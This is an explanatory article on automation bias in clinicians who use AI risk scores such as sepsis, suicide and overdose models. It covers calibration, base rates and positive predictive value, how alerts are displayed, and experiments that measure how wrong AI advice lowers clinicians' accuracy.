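# Automation Bias and the "Not the Sole Basis" Rule When Clinicians Use AI Risk Scores

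## What AI risk scores are and how they reach a clinician

An AI risk score is a number or category that software computes from a patient's data to estimate how likely an event or condition is. Hospitals use such scores to watch for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), sudden deterioration on a ward and suicide risk. Pharmacists see a score for opioid overdose risk, and insurers can consult a risk score before they approve a treatment. Richwine, Everson and Nong found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026) that 70% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict inpatients' risks or how their conditions would develop.

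AI risk scores often come with a proviso that they must not be the sole basis for a decision. This safeguard depends on clinicians weighing the score against everything else in the case and departing from it when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking and weighing the other evidence, could prevent this. How much clinicians need to correct, and how difficult that is, depends on how the scores work.

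### What goes into a score

The simplest kind of risk score, such as an early warning score, gives each vital sign points for how abnormal it is and adds them up. Staff used to do this on paper and sometimes made mistakes. *Impact of Electronic Versus Paper Vital Sign Observations on Length of Stay* describes these errors as one of the shortcomings of paper charts. Electronic charts add up the points automatically.

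An AI score replaces the hand-made points with weights that an algorithm learns from past patients. Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 such tools in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* and found that the most common method was logistic regression, an old statistical technique that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. REACH VET, the suicide-risk model of the US Veterans Health Administration (VA), works this way, with 61 inputs that include diagnoses, prior suicide attempts and use of emergency care. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, uses a more flexible method, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. It has 66 inputs and gives every patient a new score from 0 to 100 every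 15 minutes.

Clinicians can look up the formula for some scores but not others. The Royal College of Physicians publishes the formula for NEWS, its early warning score. According to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, Epic has not published the structure of its Deterioration Index, which has a similar purpose. A doctor who doesn't know a score's inputs can't tell whether a patient's fever is additional evidence or already counted in the score.

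### Ranking patients and giving true probabilities

A score can be good in two ways. The first is discrimination, which means giving higher scores to patients who go on to have the event than to those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

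Calibration is the agreement between estimated risk and what happens. If a score is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10% have or develop the condition. AUC doesn't measure calibration. Halving every estimate from a well-calibrated score would make every probability wrong by a factor of two, but the AUC would stay the same because the order of the patients wouldn't change.

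*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model. But the Framingham model overestimated risk. If treatment started at an estimated risk of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, almost twice the 110 selected by QRISK2.

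Calibration also often worsens when a model is used in a new hospital. A model trained at a hospital where the disease is common will tend to overestimate risk at one where it is rarer. Calibration can worsen even within one hospital as its patient population changes.

Some scores are not probabilities. The sepsis score runs from 0 to 100, but Tuttle, Maas and colleagues point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) that it is not an absolute probability, so a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. The overdose score in NarxCare, a commercial product for prescribers and pharmacists, runs from 0 to 999.

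### Thresholds, false alarms and the base rate

Someone has to pick a threshold, the score at or above which the software flags a patient or suggests an action. A false positive is a flagged patient who does not have the condition and will not develop it. A false negative is a patient who has the condition or will develop it, but whom the software did not flag. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

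In a hypothetical example, 1% of 10,000 patients have the condition. At the chosen threshold, the software flags 80% of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not (so its specificity is 90%).

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

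The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have, or will have, the condition. Here it is 80 out of 1,070, or about 7.5%. It is this low even though the software is working properly, because healthy patients outnumber sick ones 99 to 1. A 10% error rate among the healthy therefore produces 990 false flags, far more than the 80 correct ones. A flagged patient's risk is still 7.5%, compared with 1% for the average patient, so "high risk" is a fair description in relative terms, but the patient probably does not have the condition.

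The positive predictive value depends on the base rate. If 10% of the patients had the condition, the same software at the same threshold would produce 800 true flags and 900 false ones, a positive predictive value of 47%. A stricter threshold also raises the positive predictive value, but the software then misses more sick patients. If it flagged only 4% of the healthy patients and 60% of the sick ones, the original population would produce 60 true flags and 396 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 13%, and the software would miss 40 sick patients instead of 20.

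Real scores behave much like the invented one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new Epic model, which 731 hospitals use, on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The model had a good AUC, between 0.82 and 0.92, but at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUC than MetroHealth in Cleveland, which had the best (0.85 versus 0.92), but a higher positive predictive value (26% versus 20%), because its base rate of sepsis was more than three times as high.

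The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Each site had tuned the model to its own past patients, so a clinician who moved between them would have had to relearn what a score of 30 meant. Developers are often vague about how they set thresholds. Only 35 of the papers Gray and colleagues reviewed explained the rule for sorting patients into categories, and 17 of those used an arbitrary cut-off.

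The rate of false alarms also depends on how one counts them. Tuttle and colleagues studied the same sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals. When they counted each hospital stay once, the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. When they counted each score separately and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The second figure is probably closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences.

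With very rare events the arithmetic becomes extreme. REACH VET flags the 0.1% of VA patients with the highest estimated risk of suicide. Using data from 2018, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, found that this came to about 6,276 people a month, of whom on average 3.4 died by suicide in the next 30 days. That is a positive predictive value of 0.05%, although the flagged group's death rate was 19 times that of everyone else. About 98% of the suicides were among patients below the threshold. Even a perfect list of that length could not have done better than 2.8%, since only about 179 VA patients died by suicide in a month. (The VA has since developed a successor with 650 predictors, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with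 elevated suicide* describes.)

Whether a low positive predictive value is acceptable depends on what follows the flag. Giving 1,070 people a phone call or an extra blood test in order to reach 80 may be worthwhile. Refusing all 1,070 a medicine because 80 of them are in danger is harder to justify. A clinician who accepts every flag in the invented example will be wrong about 990 patients, while one who dismisses every flag will be right 93% of the time but miss all 80 who needed help. To do better, the clinician needs information about the patient that the software lacks.

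### How a score enters the work

The least intrusive form is a number in the record, near the vital signs, which the clinician can look at or ignore. The Epic Deterioration Index works this way, and hundreds of hospitals use it, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*.

An interrupting alert removes that choice, at least for a moment. When a patient's sepsis score crosses the hospital's threshold, a warning appears on the clinician's screen. Hospitals can silence repeat warnings for some hours. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, there were far fewer alerts, but the positive predictive value stayed low. When Tuttle and colleagues tried the same thing, the model's AUC, calculated across individual scores, fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They attribute the drop to early false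 alarms silencing later alerts that would have mattered.

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in which the way a risk score was displayed greatly affected whether clinicians acted on it. A model estimated each neurology patient's risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days, and the trial included every visit where the estimate was 2% or more. In one group, the clinician got a pop-up window. In the other, a side panel showed the words "elevated suicide risk score", and the clinician could open the same window by hovering over them. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits in the pop-up group (121 of 289) and 4% in the side-panel group (12 of 307). The model and threshold were the same in both groups, so the tenfold difference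 came from the display. The researchers found no record of suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group over the following 30 days, so it is unknown whether the extra assessments helped patients.

A sorted worklist covers a whole population at once. Government Executive (2025) reported that REACH VET scans the VA's records each month and puts its list on a dashboard for a coordinator at each facility. False negatives do not appear on the list, and the coordinator has no particular reason to think about a patient who is not on it.

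The last form is a gate, a step that the clinician must pass before going further. Every US state keeps a database of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* (Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48 states require prescribers or pharmacists to check it before they prescribe or dispense. NarxCare is part of 52 of the 54 state and territorial programmes, so the check will usually show its score too. An insurer's approval process can also be a gate if a reviewer sees a score before deciding whether to pay. A false positive at a gate can leave the patient without treatment. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how a pharmacist who trusts a score that is too high may decline to fill a prescription and leave the patient in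 disabling pain.

### How researchers test reliance

Reliance is hard to study in ordinary care because when a clinician agrees with a correct score, an observer can't tell whether the clinician followed it or reached the same view alone. So most experiments use vignettes, which are written patient cases with a known answer, and include some automated outputs that are deliberately wrong.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) illustrate the design well in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states a series of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two cases came with no AI, as a baseline. Six came with a model's estimates, and in three of those the model was systematically biased. One biased model, for instance,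 gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the X-ray the model had used. Accuracy was the share of all diagnostic judgements that were correct.

Other studies use different designs. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians in Japan read 16 cases, half with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses and half without. The list included the correct diagnosis in eight of the 16 cases. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive-care doctors chose drug and fluid doses with no advice, with information about what other doctors had done, with an AI's recommendation,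 or with an AI's recommendation and an explanation. Including the other doctors' choices helps separate deference to a machine from deference to advice in general.

Researchers usually report results in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. Baseline accuracy in the study by Jabbour and colleagues was 73.0%, and with the biased model it fell by 11.3 percentage points, to about 62%. (A fall of 11.3 *per cent* would have left it at about 65%.) The 95% confidence interval for that fall was 7.2 to 15.5 points. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed such an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the interval ran from 2.7 points worse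 to 7.2 points better. The study therefore did not show that explanations help, though it could not rule out a modest benefit.

The limits of vignettes affect any conclusion drawn from them. The clinician is filling in a web survey, with no real patient and no colleague to ask for a second opinion. The errors are also limited to wrong diagnoses, which researchers can plant because a diagnosis is either right or wrong. A forecast is harder to fault, since a 7% risk of sepsis may have been a good estimate even if the patient never gets sepsis. Most of the scores on hospital screens are forecasts, and most of their flags are false alarms, which is a different experience from seeing three wrong diagnoses in an afternoon.

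Hospitals, vendors and lawmakers all count on the clinician to correct the score. Does that happen?

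## Automation bias: what it is and how it is measured

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied pilots and cockpit automation, introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. For example, a pilot who sees a fire warning and shuts down the engine without looking at any other instrument has taken the shortcut, whether or not there is a fire. The shortcut causes an error only if the warning is false.

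Mosier and colleagues distinguish two errors that can result from automation bias. A commission error is acting on an automated output that is wrong. For example, electrocardiogram software can suggest a diagnosis along with the heart tracing. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of cases in which the software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

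An omission error is a failure to act because the automated system raised no flag, as when a ward doctor puts off examining a sick patient because the sepsis score is low. Such errors are hard to detect afterwards because there is no alert to review. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test, so the size of the drop may not be the same in ordinary screening.

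Doctors had used computer advice for decades before much research examined the errors it can cause. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the evidence on clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians about a patient. Most studies found that it improved performance overall, but they often overlooked the new errors it introduced. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice from such software makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. At that rate, clinicians who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong without advice would get about 25 wrong with wrong advice.

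In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) found both kinds of error in one experiment. Correct alerts prevented many prescribing mistakes. But participants missed more problems when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software at all, and wrong alerts led them to make additional mistakes. The researchers worry that software meant as an extra safeguard ends up replacing the clinician's own checks. Making the software more accurate reduces the total number of errors but can strengthen the bias, so that clinicians are less likely to catch the failures that remain.

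### Errors that resemble automation bias

Complacency is a failure to keep watch over a system that usually works. Researchers had mostly studied it separately from automation bias until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) proposed a single attention-based model of both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. It affected both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* identifies the end of a shift as another time when people are least likely to catch a machine's mistakes.

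Researchers disagree about how to distinguish complacency from automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. By that distinction, the breast-screening readers who overlooked unmarked cancers would be complacent, whereas Mosier's definition counts their omission errors as automation bias. This wider definition suits risk scores better because a falsely low score can be as dangerous as a falsely high one.

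Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate too close to the first number one sees. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number shifts later estimates towards it. The anchor can be an AI score or a colleague's guess. An anchored clinician may review all the evidence and still end up too close to the first number, whereas in the classic form of automation bias the clinician stops looking at the evidence. The two overlap, since Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a machine's output as one facet of automation bias.

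Confirmation bias starts from the clinician's own idea. A doctor who suspects pneumonia gives too much weight to findings that fit and too little to those that don't. If the suspicion is wrong, the bias can lead the doctor to reject good advice based on a score.

Alert fatigue and distrust of algorithms (algorithm aversion) both lead to under-reliance. In alert fatigue, clinicians who have seen too many false alarms start dismissing alerts without reading them. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to take advice from a machine because it is a machine. In some experiments, however, people give more weight to an algorithm's advice than people usually give to another person's.

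Some of what researchers record as automation bias may be ordinary advice-taking. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. However, a wrong score can reach more doctors than a colleague's wrong advice, because everyone who opens the record sees it, whether or not they asked for advice.

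### How researchers measure it

Agreement between clinicians and a score is the easiest thing to measure, but a high rate does not by itself prove automation bias. In the invented population of 10,000 patients described earlier, the software left 8,930 unflagged, so a clinician who never looked at the score and never treated anybody would agree with it 89% of the time. Accurate clinicians will also often agree with an accurate score. If each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of questions (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%), even if the score has no influence on the clinician.

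Recording the clinician's answer before and after the advice is more informative. Goddard and colleagues proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician has the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches to a wrong answer. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the studies in the Goddard review found rates of 6% to 11%. The count leaves out cases in which bad advice reassured a clinician who was already wrong. It also requires a first answer, which clinicians seldom write down in ordinary care.

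For estimates on a scale, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.25. It would be 0 if the doctor stayed at 20% and 1 if the doctor moved to 60%. A doctor who moved away from the score, to 10%, would have a weight of −0.25. The measure is undefined when the score equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero, and it can give extreme values when the two are close.

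People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an algorithm moved 54% of the way. That sounds like a lot, but whether it was too much depends on the quality of the advice. Moving halfway makes sense if the clinician and the score are about equally accurate and their errors are independent. When one is better, it deserves more weight. For unbiased estimates with independent errors, the best weight on the advice is

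(clinician's error variance) / (clinician's error variance + score's error variance)

where the variance is the average squared error. If the clinician's typical error is 20 percentage points and the score's is 10, the best weight is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. Doctors who gave this score a weight of 0.54 would be relying on it too little.

The core of Mosier's definition is that people stop checking, which neither switches nor weights measure. In a further analysis of the prescribing experiment, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi therefore measured how long participants viewed the information they needed to verify a prescription. Participants checked less when they had decision support, and when the software was wrong, less checking was associated with more errors. Even this measure can overstate how carefully people check, because some open the right information and still don't notice that it contradicts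 the software.

Findings on automation bias conflict, perhaps because studies measure reliance in so many ways. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found that many studies reported automation bias while others found little or none, and that results also conflicted for experts working in their own field. They suspect that the tasks differed in ways the studies did not describe well enough.

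### An experiment that measured switches and anchoring

Rosbach and colleagues measured both in the same people. They asked 25 pathologists, two trainees and one non-physician member of a pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Some genetic tests on tumours are reliable only if the sample has enough tumour DNA, so an overestimate can lead to a false negative. Pathologists usually make this estimate by eye because counting takes too long, and their answers often differ widely.

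Each participant judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, judged the same images with a screen showing an AI's estimate, the cells it had detected, and example images meant to explain its reasoning. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model, so its mistakes were real. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because the researchers had trained it on only one of the three image collections they used.

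To count switches, the researchers classified each estimate by whether it put the tumour percentage above or below 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted answers, participants had switched to the AI's side of that threshold. They went from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38. The researchers report the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%.

That percentage is a share of all 560 answers, including those where the AI was right or the participant was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among the cases where this error was possible. More of the 67 switches were harmful than helpful, yet estimates were on average closer to the true percentage with the AI. Both can be true because a change in an estimate counts as a switch only if it crosses the 25% line, regardless of its size.

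| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Right-to-wrong switches | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those switches | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight on the participant's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

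The weights in the table measure anchoring. They come from a regression that finds the mix of the participant's first estimate and the AI's estimate that best predicts the participant's final one. Across the whole experiment, the expert participants gave nearly as much weight to the AI's estimate (0.44) as to their own first estimate (0.55). The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's first one, and 0.30 when it was further away. Participants could apparently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but bad advice still influenced them.

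Participants relied on the AI more under the countdown, but they did not make harmful switches more often. The researchers used a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1, and its average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant increase. (This version ignores direction, so someone who moves from 20% to 10% after advice of 40% gets 0.25 instead of −0.5.) Errors after harmful switches were also larger under time pressure, but the researchers did not test this difference. It could be due to chance, because each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely.

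Participants relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone, and more if they felt more confident while using it. These effects were modest. For example, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15.

The experiment's main weakness is that nobody judged the images twice without AI. A pathologist who estimates 24% one day may well estimate 27% two weeks later, so some of the 38 switches may be ordinary inconsistency. The weights have a similar problem. After a poor first estimate, a second estimate of the same image will tend to be closer to the truth, and so closer to an accurate AI estimate, even if the pathologist ignores the AI. The experiment therefore probably overstates the AI's influence somewhat. Rosbach and colleagues name other limits, such as the lack of clinical background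 on the patients and the difference between a countdown and the pressure of a full day's caseload.

### When deferring to a score makes sense

A score can cause automation bias and still be worth showing. Suppose clinicians are right in a share *b* of cases when they work alone, *r* when they see a correct score and *w* when they see a wrong one. If the score is correct with probability *p*, showing it improves accuracy when

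*p·r* + (1 − *p*)*·w* > *b*

As long as *r* is greater than *w*, this is the same as *p* > (*b* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*).

With the invented values *b* = 0.70, *r* = 0.80 and *w* = 0.50, *p* must be greater than 0.20 / 0.30, or two thirds. A correct score raises the clinicians' accuracy by 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 20, so the score must be right more than twice as often as it is wrong to improve their accuracy overall. If it is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises from 70% to 77%, even though it falls to 50% on the cases where the score is wrong.

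Making clinicians more suspicious of this score could therefore lower their overall accuracy. If a warning makes them discount the score whether it is right or wrong, *r* might fall to 0.75 and *w* rise to 0.65. A wrong score would then lower accuracy by only 5 points instead of 20, but overall accuracy would fall from 77% to 74%. The warning would improve overall accuracy only if clinicians became better at telling when the score is wrong.

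The formula treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are in medicine. It also assumes that clinicians working alone would do equally well on the cases the score gets right and those it gets wrong. The value of *p* also depends on which patients one counts. In the invented population of 10,000, the software classified 90% of all patients correctly, but only 7.5% of those it flagged had the condition. A clinician deciding what to do about a flag needs the second figure. With the values above, it is far below the two thirds required for treating the flag as a diagnosis.

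### Is it bias to always follow a better score?

Imagine a doctor who is right 70% of the time on her own but always follows a score that is right 90% of the time, without examining the evidence behind it. Her accuracy is 90%, compared with 77% for the colleagues in the previous example, who sometimes overrule the same score.

It seems odd to call a clinician biased for accepting a good risk score without checking it. Bias usually means a systematic departure from some standard, and if the standard is getting the answer right, she does better than colleagues who introduce errors by second-guessing the score. Checking also takes time that she could spend on another patient. Nobody calls a doctor biased for accepting a potassium result without repeating the test. In an older trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language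 model that OpenAI released in 2023, had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access helped so little, but the physicians who had it would probably have done better by copying GPT-4's answers.

However, Mosier's definition concerns how a person reaches a decision, and this doctor follows the score instead of looking for herself. She will follow it even when it rests on another patient's blood result, an error that a glance at the chart might reveal. She also relies on the score staying as good as it was. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable system may keep making confident predictions about patients unlike those in its training data, and that a busy clinician may not question them. If all her colleagues followed the score as she does, no disagreements would alert the hospital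 that the score had deteriorated.

One side compares her with herself working alone, and she does better than that. The other compares her with a doctor who follows the score in most cases and overrules it in the right ones, and she might do worse than that doctor. For a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of error are equally bad, overruling the score helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. This score is wrong in only 10% of cases, so she would need to find a group of patients for whom it is wrong more often than right. If she could find them by reading the chart but doesn't look, it is fair to call this automation bias, and patients are worse off. If she couldn't find them, following the score is the best she can do, but her review doesn't protect patients from its mistakes.

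## What clinicians do when the score is wrong: the experiments

In experiments where the software is wrong, the effect on clinicians' accuracy ranges from a collapse to no loss. Much of this variation depends on who took part, how hard the cases were and what the researchers used as a comparison.

### Biased models and X-ray heat maps

The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is especially informative about hospital care because it was large and first measured how accurate clinicians were without the model. The model scored each of three possible diagnoses from 0 to 100. Biased scores lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, while scores from the standard model, trained to be reasonably accurate, raised it by only 2.9 points.

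The loss is about four times the gain. By the break-even formula given earlier, showing such scores would improve accuracy overall only if sound scores outnumbered biased ones by about four to one. (This is a rough figure. If the true gain were one point smaller, the ratio would be six to one.)

The Hospitalist reported that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. To build the model that overrated pneumonia in people aged 80 or over, the researchers trained it to estimate age from an X-ray, then presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia. An 85-year-old whose breathing trouble came from heart failure would get a high pneumonia score, and a clinician who trusted it would add a false diagnosis of pneumonia. Real models can learn similar shortcuts by accident. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior researchers, told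 the University of Michigan that if doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on that data could learn that women are at low risk.

Doctors could see from the heat maps that something was wrong with the age-biased model, without knowing anything about machine learning. A sound pneumonia model's heat maps highlighted parts of the lung, where the infection occurs, while the biased model's highlighted the collarbones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when participants saw the heat maps, which was not clearly less than the fall without them. Sarah Jabbour, the lead researcher, said the team had expected participants to notice the problem and stop relying on the scores.

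It is unclear whether the clinicians ignored the heat maps, misread them, or saw the problem and trusted the score anyway. The researchers acknowledge that other kinds of clinician might have understood the explanations better than the hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who took part.

Explanations may also lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations too much, according to Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), which summarises a review of 45 studies. Citations seem to have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered the same questions with and without a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with its help. But when the model was wrong, physicians who had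 been right alone kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. They kept it 92% of the time if the wrong advice came without a supporting citation and 35% if it came with one.

Physicians were also more willing to accept good advice when it came with a citation. Those who had answered incorrectly without the model adopted its correct answer 77% of the time when it had a citation and 34% when it did not. The physicians apparently took a citation as a reason to follow the model, whether or not the model was right. However, answers with citations may have differed from the others in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole effect.

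### False mammogram categories

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, the standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each image they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

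| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category less than half the time when it was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which can lead to unnecessary tests. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced radiologists gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten, so it made sense for them to follow it.

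Sánchez points out that a 30% error rate is far higher than that of the systems radiologists actually use. Flags from a risk score can be wrong even more often, since about three quarters or more of the sepsis alerts described earlier were false alarms. But a nurse who gets such alerts is very unlikely to see ten correct ones in a row at the start, so would not begin with the same trust.

A more serious weakness is that the radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions. The 60-point gap in the inexperienced group is between their accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how far wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy from what they could have done alone. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and medical students judged 21 eardrum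 images, and a made-up AI gave the wrong diagnosis for three. Participants did worse on those three even before seeing any advice, although the gap widened afterwards. The same caution applies to *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, in which clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared consultations in which physicians could see the AI's diagnosis with consultations in which the AI ran hidden in the background. When the AI was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 56.9% of the time if they could see its answer (29 of 51) and 40.4% of the time if they could not (19 of 47). Some cases evidently mislead doctors and software in the same way, so the 56.9% figure alone would overstate how much physicians relied on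 the AI. The difference of 16.5 percentage points is the better measure of the AI's influence, and it was not statistically significant.

### When outcomes contradict the label

Participants in a vignette study often never learn whether they were right, but a doctor who uses a score for months sees what happens to patients and might gradually discover that the score is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn this way.

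Physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. Each saw 60 fictitious patients, 30 of whom an AI had supposedly classified as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was false, because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

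The first experiment had 105 physicians and a drug that worked. The second had 118 other physicians and a drug that did nothing.

| | Working drug, "high sensitivity" | Working drug, "low sensitivity" | Useless drug, "high sensitivity" | Useless drug, "low sensitivity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery if treated | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery if untreated | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
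| Patients the physicians treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Average rating of effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

With the working drug, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated. About seven of them did not recover but would have with the drug. The equivalent number in the "high sensitivity" group was fewer than two.

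The physicians treated more of the patients falsely labelled "high sensitivity", so more of them recovered, about 19 of 30 compared with about 14 in the other group. A physician who only counted recoveries would have thought the AI was right. To find the error, the physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

When the drug was useless, about 21 of the 30 patients in each group recovered, whatever the physician did. Physicians left an average of 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover. They still gave the drug an average rating of 47 for that group and 68 for the other.

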